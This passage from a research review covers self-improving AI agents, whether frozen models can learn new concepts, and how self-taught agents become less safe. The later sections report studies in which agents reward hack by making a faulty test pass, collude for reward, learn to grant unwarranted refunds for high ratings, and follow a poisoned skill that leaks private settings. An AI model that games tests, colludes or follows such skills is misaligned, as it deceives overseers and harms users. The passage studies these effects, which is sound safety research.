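| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions, where a coin toss would be right half the time, occurred because the starting agent's answers weren't in the required format and all counted as wrong. Part of the rise to 0.710 therefore comes from the agent learning to format its answers. The advantage over the version with rewritten instructions wasn't statistically significant. The experiment does show that hyperagents can replace the work people had to do to adapt the older system to each new field.

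The meta agents added code to record each generation's scores and a memory to store their own conclusions. In one entry, an agent wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and recommended combining them. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the agent recorded that the previous change had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

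Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents, which do the improving, had themselves improved. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a task agent for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent's best result was a median score of 0.0, while those from the earlier runs reached 0.630. The gain came mainly from the meta agent, since transferring it alone still gave 0.620, whereas transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

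This is the best evidence in this line of work that an agent can get better at improving agents. But the initial agent again couldn't produce answers in the right format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix such problems had a large advantage from the start. That advantage looks temporary in a longer test. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, systems that began with an experienced hyperagent reached 0.640 and systems that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

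The main experiments still fix the rule for choosing parents. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon came up with a version of a standard method that balances trying good options against trying neglected ones. Their rules grew more elaborate but didn't beat a simple human-written rule. The average score over the two fields was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

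### Letting the evaluator change

Hyperagents can't change the evaluator, the tasks or the model. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method, loosens the restriction on the evaluator. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

The system evolves evaluators alongside the agents whose work they score. If both changed continually, nobody could tell whether a rising score meant better work or a more lenient evaluator. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into periods and use one fixed evaluator for all the work in each. During a period, the system also develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences have accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it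 does better. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old work as needed.

In the ranking of evaluators, this is a learned judge that is repeatedly tested against a more reliable standard, a fixed set of known answers. It is useful for tasks where a benchmark exists for judging work but not for producing it. For example, there is no answer key for writing a paper, but there are records of which papers reviewers accepted.

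Adding an evolving code reviewer helped even in coding, where tests already exist. On DeepSWE, with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's best agent passed 82.1% of the held-back tasks. The same kind of search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%, and the model in its ordinary harness reached 68.8%. The two searches were level at first, but the one with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents while the other kept improving. On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine led by only 71.7% to 69.9%, though its search was cheaper.

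The results for writing papers look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from the system with a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from the Red Queen system, with about the same amount of search. But the reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 5% of the papers by the best writing agent overall, and another accepted 86%. No person reviewed any of the papers, so it is unclear whether the agents became better at research writing or only at pleasing AI reviewers.

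The system found and partly corrected one such weakness. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the conferences' decisions 80% of the time. But equal rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and this method penalises a reviewer for accepting an AI-written paper even when the paper deserves acceptance.

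Olympiad proofs provide a stricter test. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 on each figure. When Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08. The evolved prover also earned full marks on fewer proofs (48.3%, compared with 55.0%), because many of its proofs were only nearly complete.

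### Did improvement speed up?

If better improvers make still better improvers, each round of the search should achieve more than the last. None of these experiments shows such acceleration over a sustained period. *Hyperagents* reports that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations and states that its results don't establish self-accelerating progress. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible, as the third position would predict.

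The Red Queen results give that explanation some support, since changing the evaluator kept one search going after another had stalled. But progress in that search also slowed. In the paper-writing experiment, one writer scored 38.8%, and the best writer in the whole run scored 40.5% after about five times as much search. A plateau near 100% would mean little, because scores can't go any higher, but this one is at about 40%.

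Much of the improvement expected from self-modification has also come from better models. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent that Wang and colleagues adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 40% of its SWE-bench tasks without any search, twice the original agent's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DeepSWE, the harness that Iacob and colleagues evolved raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 13 points when the model reasoned briefly, but by less than three when it reasoned at length. A good harness seems to make up for some of what a model doesn't work out for itself, and there is less to make up for as models improve.

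In 2025, Zhang and colleagues suggested that a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine might rewrite its own training script and so update the model as well as its code. Agents at AI companies already help people with that work, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine, hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine all leave the model's weights unchanged.

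## Can an agent learn new concepts without changing its weights?

An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine has to store whatever it discovers as text or code, which the same frozen model must later interpret. This works if the text describes a better way to edit a file, because the model's training data already covered files. It may not work if the text describes an idea unlike anything in that data. Byrnes thinks it won't, and this is part of his case against today's agents.

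### Copying a learner

In a March 2026 essay, Byrnes illustrates what he calls "real" continual learning with programs such as AlphaZero and the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each program chooses its next action and has a rule for permanently adjusting its weights so that later actions will be better. It can start with random weights and reach expert play without ever seeing an expert. The learner gains new ways of understanding its situation, and each one builds on those before it. Byrnes says longer context windows and better notes address a different problem, losing track of information. He doesn't think any system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

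Language models learn well by imitation, but Byrnes argues that a model would not learn how to learn by imitating a learner. He imagines training a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next move of a deep Q network as that network learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data.

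The deep Q network improved by changing its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search every possible program, find the one that had produced the moves, and run it. A real transformer can only find the closest match among the things it can compute. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, and that a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

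Byrnes makes an exception for small amounts of learning. Activations can mimic a few weight updates, so a future model might match whatever people can learn in a minute. A model can also imitate someone who has spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data already covers the subject. But he doubts that it can imitate the process of learning well enough to develop a field that nobody has written about.

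Algorithm distillation trains transformers on records of other programs learning. Byrnes thinks researchers in this area confuse learning how to learn with learning the task. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak point, then beats the boss in five minutes, has only learned how to beat that boss. A fairer test would cut off the records before the original program finished improving and check whether the transformer improved beyond that point. A commenter offered a graph as a counterexample, then agreed that it didn't show such improvement.

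Another commenter built a small network that imitated a standard strategy for choosing among gambling machines with unknown payouts. Its training runs lasted 50 steps, but it kept learning successfully until step 100. This suggests that a network can copy a simple learning rule and use it for longer than its training runs lasted. But this network, unlike a transformer, had a memory that it updated at every step, and the rule was far simpler than the one that trains a deep Q network.

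One reader objected that this argument is more about the transformer's design than about imitation, and would apply however developers trained the model. Byrnes agreed that he holds this broader view too, and said he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

### The textbooks and the missing subject

In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes described a test of his view. Developers would remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

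Linear algebra is a hard case because its concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning off its line. To understand that, a reader has to know how a matrix acts on a vector, which requires knowing matrix multiplication. Most sentences in the textbook connect two such ideas, and Byrnes calls these sentences "unintelligible gobbledygook" to anyone who knows neither idea.

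A transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. After the top layer, the model chooses the next token. This whole process is called a forward pass. Within a pass, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones. For example, layer 4 can't use what layer 7 worked out about an earlier token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass, no matter how many tokens the model processes at once.

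Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has 60 layers and needs four layers to work out each new concept after working out the earlier ones. It could work out a chain of 15 new concepts in one pass, but would then have no layers left for answering the question. If its weights already contained those concepts, it could recognise them almost immediately and use most of its layers to answer the question.

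Byrnes argues that reasoning in writing doesn't remove this limit, even though each token the model writes starts another pass. The model's notes are just more text in the context window, like an extra chapter of the textbook. Because the weights haven't changed, the model reads both the textbook and the notes "with fresh eyes" at every token. If one pass is too short to make sense of eigenvectors from the best possible textbook, adding notes to the textbook won't make it long enough.

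A person could learn from the same books because her brain changes as she reads. After a few weeks, she would understand her own notes and sentences that had meant nothing to her before. If she could send those notes back in time to herself before she began, she would still need weeks of study to understand them. Byrnes thinks a model would fail just as badly if it had the notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices in the nineteenth century.

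If Byrnes is right, a skill library has the same weakness. An agent can save a description of a new idea, but the description would help only if the model could already understand it. He does accept that a model can carry out any calculation in writing, one mechanical step at a time, without knowing what the calculation is for. So an agent might use a saved procedure correctly without understanding it, though it would probably have trouble noticing when the procedure was wrong or working out what to try next.

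### Could better explanations make up for fixed weights?

The commenter who debated this most extensively with Byrnes agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought later ones might pass without a change of method. The model can write down a conclusion it reaches in its top layers, and that text enters the bottom layer on the next pass. A good explanation also takes less work to understand than to produce. In the invented example, if an explanation let the model grasp each concept in one layer instead of four, the chain of 15 concepts would leave 45 layers for the question.

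The model also keeps a key-value cache, which stores activations for every token it has processed so that it can use them when processing later tokens. After the model writes a paragraph explaining matrices, for example, the activations stored at the final full stop might summarise the idea in a form that later passes can look up directly. The commenter argued that, for predicting the next token, such a cache serves much the same purpose as updated weights would.

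Another reader pointed out that early layers can use only cache entries containing what even earlier layers had worked out, so they can't directly use the richer results from higher layers. To pass a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to express it as tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the top layer holds thousands of numbers. The commenter agreed but thought that models might manage anyway. A 500-token explanation can carry up to about 8,300 bits, which is plenty for a definition and an example, provided that the model explains the idea well.

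Reinforcement learning might teach an agent to learn new concepts without changing its weights. If developers reward a model for succeeding at long tasks, they favour explanations that the model itself can use later. It might learn to compare a new idea with things it already knows, write several explanations of the same idea, and switch to another when one isn't working. The commenter expected this to be messy and very inefficient, but said the same of human progress in linear algebra, which consists mostly of a handful of important contributions.

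The commenter finally replied that automating AI research may not require much of this ability, because statistics, optimisation and deep learning already have well-developed concepts and there is still a lot of useful work to do with them. If so, Byrnes's limit could still be real, but it would matter less. Agents that could never invent linear algebra might still help build a different kind of AI that could, and Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually.

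Byrnes maintained that no possible text could explain eigenvectors, within one pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The commenter still found it plausible that such a text would exist for some model in the near future, "though perhaps a bit less now" than earlier in the discussion. A third reader was fairly convinced by Byrnes, but asked what would happen if engineers fed the last layer's output for the previous token into the model's first layer. Information could then return to the first layer without first being turned into words.

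The disagreement depends largely on how many layers a model needs to use a well-explained idea, which neither of them had measured. Byrnes's case is strongest if every forward pass must rebuild the whole chain of concepts. But a particular step in a proof might need only the last one or two concepts, in which case good notes could be enough.

### Models with gaps in their knowledge

When Byrnes proposed the linear algebra test, nobody had run it. But researchers have trained smaller models on restricted text and tried to teach them what was missing. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) come closest to his test in *LittleLearner*. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of text suited to American elementary schools, after filtering out the concepts, facts and vocabulary that children learn later. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model said it was a cat with two faces.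 For comparison, they trained another model of the same size on unfiltered text.

They then gave the restricted model three worked solutions for each type of mathematics problem. These helped a little with elementary-school problems but not with problems from later grades. Written explanations made no difference at either level. Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

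Byrnes would have predicted this, but the experiment doesn't show that frozen weights were the cause. Li and colleagues also trained the restricted model further with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Training on problems from all grades worked no better than training on elementary-school problems alone, and neither brought the model close to the unfiltered one on later-grade mathematics. So changing the weights, at least with that amount of training, didn't supply the missing concepts either. The model may also have been too small, since larger models tend to be better at learning from context, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

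In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) left a single concept, the number zero, out of the training of small models. The models trained on sums using the digits 1 to 9 and saw the symbol 0 only at the end of answers such as 10. When tested on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0, none of them could handle zero as a number, including two models with a billion parameters.

Training on a few examples quickly changed this. With 64 sums involving zero in a training set of 10,000, a model that had already learned English got over 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model that hadn't learned English first, although its English texts contained no arithmetic. Changing the weights can teach a small model a simple concept from little data. Zeng and colleagues didn't try putting the examples in the context window, so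 their experiments don't show whether that would have worked too.

They also tried leaving out other digits. The models performed best without a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst without 0 or 9. One possible reason is that a model can place a missing 5 between its neighbours, while 0 and 9 each have only one neighbour. If so, models may be better at filling gaps within what they have learned than at going beyond it.

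*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can learn something new from context alone. The researchers' largest model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931, when there were no digital computers to program. They showed a series of such models a few short Python programs, asked them to write others, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

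Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a program to decode it. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus. This required following an unfamiliar notation well enough to reverse what the program did. But people understood codes and subtraction long before 1931, so the model was applying old ideas in a new notation. The filtering was also imperfect. The model can produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so later texts about computers may have got through as well.

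*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on texts from 1800 to 1875. The model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which gives an idea of what happens when old concepts don't fit. Byrnes's opponent hoped that models would use analogies to teach themselves new ideas, but analogies only help with this if the model can tell where they fail.

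Researchers can't remove a subject from a large commercial model after training, so they test such models on material the models are unlikely to have seen. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks written by experts, each requiring knowledge the model has to get from a text in its context. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tested twelve methods for learning from context on the same benchmark and found that they did only slightly better than giving the model the full text.

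*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems* (2025) used much simpler material. It generated artificial languages from random grammar rules and had models predict the next symbol. Every model did worse than a program that just counts which symbols tend to follow the last few, even when the model could reason in writing first.

Both sets of results come from older models, and scores on unfamiliar tasks can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Results on its games are good evidence that a frozen model can learn unfamiliar rules while it plays. But the games don't involve anything like the long chain of concepts in linear algebra, so a model could master them and still fail Byrnes's test.

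A larger model with an early cutoff date could provide a better test. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. An easier version, close to what Byrnes proposed, would give the model Einstein's papers and see whether it could solve problems that the papers leave open.

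### Do the proofs of 2026 contain new concepts?

Byrnes wrote in early 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, weren't producing useful new conceptual frameworks. AI has since solved much harder problems. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

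The theorem concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

- determinant = ad − bc
- permanent = ad + bc

For larger matrices, the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Not long before, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said that, of several recent advances, he was most excited by a much weaker result about the permanent. It showed that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations, which is barely more than the number of entries.

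In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the new theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. But an important theorem can have a proof that combines familiar ideas, and people had defined VP, VNP and the permanent long before the models proved anything about them.

The same is true of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Finding them in four dimensions is a great discovery, but the concept wasn't new, because mathematicians had known since the 1950s that such spheres exist in some higher dimensions.

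A committee of experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It accepted the proof but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). This finding fits the view that models are extremely good at extending and combining existing ideas, but it doesn't rule out new concepts, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

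The proofs do weaken one reason for doubt. Zeng and colleagues argued that success in competitions shows little about going beyond the training data, because models train on large amounts of similar mathematics. No training set contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP. A long proof may also need new definitions, which a model has to invent and then use correctly for the rest of the argument. If mathematicians find such a definition useful for different problems, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. They usually take years to find that out, and these proofs are only days or weeks old.

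Even then, it might not be clear where the concept came from. AI companies train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, so a model could have acquired the concept before it started on the proof. Proof checkers also complicate the comparison with people. When a commenter told Byrnes that a recent AI system seemed to make progress much as human mathematicians do, he replied that it relied on the proof checker Lean to check which proofs were valid. He didn't argue about whether a closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts, and said that time would tell.

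### Systems that change their weights during use

Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to a model that keeps training while it works. Chen and colleagues call this test-time training when the updates respond to the current query or session. One example is Titans, a design from Google Research that *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains in detail. It adds a memory to a language model in the form of a small extra network, M, whose weights change as the model reads. For each piece of text, the system produces a key k and a value v, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its error is

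‖M(k) − v‖²

The memory then adjusts its weights to reduce the error, while older associations gradually fade. Suppose the memory is a single number w, and its output is w times the key. If w starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 2, the output is off by 2. If each update corrects half of the remaining error, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The memory therefore changes most when its output is far from the value, and hardly at all when it has already stored the association.

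On BABILong, which tests whether models can combine facts scattered through a very long text, a version of Titans stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens. This is impressive for a design whose largest tested model had only 760 million parameters, but the test measures how well a model keeps track of information. To meet Byrnes's standard, the memory would have to make later material easier to understand. For example, a model that had read about matrices should learn about eigenvectors faster than one that hadn't, and the benefit should keep growing as it reads more.

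The same researchers then designed Hope, a network with a form of memory consolidation: some parts update often and others only occasionally, so that information can pass from the fast parts to the slower, more stable ones. They tested this by having a model learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. With ordinary learning from context, the model largely forgot Manchu when it started on Kalamang. With three levels of memory, it kept both languages and did almost as well as when it had learned only one.

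This comes closer to what Byrnes means, because a language is a system of connected rules rather than a list of facts. But the model already knew other languages, and people supplied the material. The result would be stronger if the model learned a system of ideas that its training hadn't prepared it for, then extended that system by itself. It would also have to keep learning for much longer, since AlphaZero improved over millions of games. Another obstacle is practical, since AI companies save money by serving many users with one set of weights, and Hope could need a different set for each user.

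A simpler kind of consolidation is to stop every so often and train the model on the best of its recent experience. One commenter, who had long argued that learning from context wouldn't be enough, now leans towards betting that slightly cleverer versions of this method will be enough. Byrnes accepts that such a system would count as a continual learner, since its weights change, but he doesn't expect it to produce useful new concepts without outside help. To change his mind, a model would have to invent a concept, train on its own work, and then solve problems it couldn't solve before, without people adding new material.

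*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, makes the transfer from text to weights much faster. It builds on context distillation, which gives a document to one copy of a model and trains a second copy, without the document, to answer questions as the first does. This can take minutes for each document. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a separate network, trained to take in a document and produce the necessary weight changes in a single pass.

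To keep the changes small, they use a technique called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, scaled by a number α:

W′ = W + αBA

A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two together contain only 32,000.

The table shows how well a model with about 2 billion parameters answered questions about long documents it could no longer see, as a share of its score when the document was in its context.

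| Method | Relative score | Time to learn a document |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation with 5 practice questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |
| Distillation with 25 practice questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |

In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. With Doc-to-LoRA, it was almost always right for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although it can normally read only 8,000.

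Byrnes called such methods "cool ideas" but didn't count them as real continual learning. Doc-to-LoRA learns to reproduce what the model would do with the document in its context. If the model can't interpret a linear algebra textbook correctly, the new weights will mostly reproduce its mistakes. The system also splits long documents into chunks and processes each one separately, so it wouldn't use what it had learned from the chapter on matrices when processing the one on eigenvectors.

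A modified version could absorb one chapter at a time and read each new chapter with the updated weights, which would allow a direct test of Byrnes's claim. Researchers could give the same linear algebra textbook to two copies of a capable model that had never seen the subject. One copy would keep the chapters in its context, and the other would absorb them into its weights. If only the second copy could solve new problems, Byrnes would be right that the weights matter, though the remedy might be easier to build than he expects. If the first copy did just as well, an agent could learn new concepts from good notes alone.

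## Does self-directed learning make behaviour harder to predict?

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks starts each one in the same state, so a test of its behaviour stays useful until someone changes the agent. But an agent that teaches itself keeps changing after the test, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. How much harder depends on what people want to predict: which abilities it will gain, when it will gain them, what it will pursue, or how it will behave in situations that its own discoveries create.

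### Four things to predict

A brain-like learner's abilities would be the hardest to predict, because it could form concepts that nobody had when its designers tested it. An agent with a skill library is limited by its frozen model, and people can estimate that limit by testing the model with an expert's instructions. The estimate can be too low, though, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better with skills revised from experience than with an expert's guide. An agent that rewrites its code has a similar limit, but the size of its gains can still surprise people. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes more than tripled the score of a model that wasn't used in the search.

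Nobody has a good way to predict when a brain-like learner will advance. Gains from skill libraries are more regular, coming quickly at first and then usually levelling off. But a change to the harness can suddenly improve performance, as when GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled after it began keeping its earlier reasoning. People made that change, but an agent editing its own code could find a similar one at any time.

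Brain-like AGI and language-model agents differ most in how predictable their goals are. The designers of a brain-like AGI couldn't tell its goals just from the drives they had written. A language-model agent usually gets its task from a prompt, and its frozen model has the same trained habits in every run. Stored text can still divert it from the task, and an agent that can edit its own standing instructions could in principle change the task as well.

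Byrnes's story of Ev, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, is about situations that a learner's own discoveries create. A skill library can do this on a small scale, because each saved skill changes what the agent reads and can do on later tasks. An agent that rewrites its code may also change how it handles what it reads. Researchers have mostly studied these effects by testing whether an agent becomes less safe as it learns.

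### Harmless practice, weaker restraint

Agents can become less safe even when nobody tries to corrupt them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven models practise harmless web and household tasks and save what they learned. They then gave the agents harmful requests. The models' weights never changed, but the share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks. The table gives results for four models on two benchmarks.

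| Model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

A longer prompt can make a model behave worse regardless of its content, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the saved lessons with extra instructions of the same length. When agents kept adding lessons as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on the web benchmark rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons but only to 38% with the extra instructions. Giving GPT-4o more lessons at a time made it less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

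The lessons describe how to get things done, and none shows an agent declining a request. They seem to make the agent readier to act in general. When the researchers read through cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found another cause. In 38.9% of Claude's household cases, the lessons mainly helped it format its output correctly. Claude had been safe in those cases only because it couldn't complete the task, so this change is better described as a gain in ability than a loss of restraint.

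Adding records of refused requests limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless web tasks. Most of the decline in safety came early in the runs, but safety continued to fall in runs of more than 800 steps, and no model returned to its original level.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls unintended harmful changes of this kind "misevolution". The researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise its strategies over three rounds of ordinary software problems. With these summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

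Another of their tests is closer to an agent that rewrites its own code. A search program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow that a Qwen2.5-72B system used for coding exercises. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. A programmer reviewing this workflow would have had little reason to object.

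### How a shortcut becomes a rule

Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds, testing it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before the drop, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It saved the episode, retrieved it when serving later customers, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

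A self-teaching agent needs every step of this process. The fault was in the evaluator, because its rating measured how pleased the customer was and left out the company's interests. Someone who knew this could have predicted which way the agent's behaviour would drift. To predict when it would drift, they would also have needed to know when a customer would make the wrong request and reward the agent for granting it.

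The same thing happened with stronger models when the researchers wrote the misleading records themselves. In each of 40 cases, an action had earned good feedback before but was wrong for the new situation. In one, a medical agent advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because earlier patients had responded well to reassurance. Leading models followed the bad pattern in more than 60% of cases, but never without the records. Telling them to treat the records only as a reference reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

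A shortcut can also make an agent less capable. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) penalised an agent more for using a coding tool than for reasoning unaided. Skipping the tool worked well on easy problems, but the agent carried this habit over to hard ones. A Qwen3-4B model with extra training in using the tool at first used it on 57.3% of hard problems. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

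In a second experiment, eight agents could collude for a higher reward if enough of them joined in. Collusion spread when only two or four agents were needed, because early successes encouraged the others, but early failures discouraged them when six or eight were needed. The same model could therefore become more or less inclined to collude, depending on how many agents were needed and what happened in the first rounds.

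In one example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this in its skill library as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up. The agent finds the skill, follows it and leaks that person's settings.

The study tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all using the MiniMax-M2.7 model. Each agent went through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three more harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm with it. For two combinations, the study also measured how harm grew with the number of malicious tasks. The first three raised the rate of harm in the new session by about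 19 percentage points, and the other six added only 6.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the finding that harmless practice makes agents less safe, because Zhao's team gave agents harmful requests after harmless practice, while Mao's team gave them harmless requests after harmful practice. Together, the results suggest that ordinary experience makes an agent more willing to help with something harmful, but that an agent usually needs a bad example before it does harm unasked.

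### Learning to cheat from teammates

Agents also learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with preregistered designs and analyses, covering 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

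| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 | 44% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, but rejecting a cheat doesn't stop other agents from learning it. Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why so many copied cheats marked as rejected. Both explanations are probably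 true, which would mean the agents were learning a new method and also losing some restraint.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. But in one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

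The effect on later work was weaker. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. It looks more like the agents were imitating what was in their context window than changing in a lasting way. Their weights were fixed, and Vaid leaves open what would happen if an accepted cheat entered a shared memory or a later model's training data.

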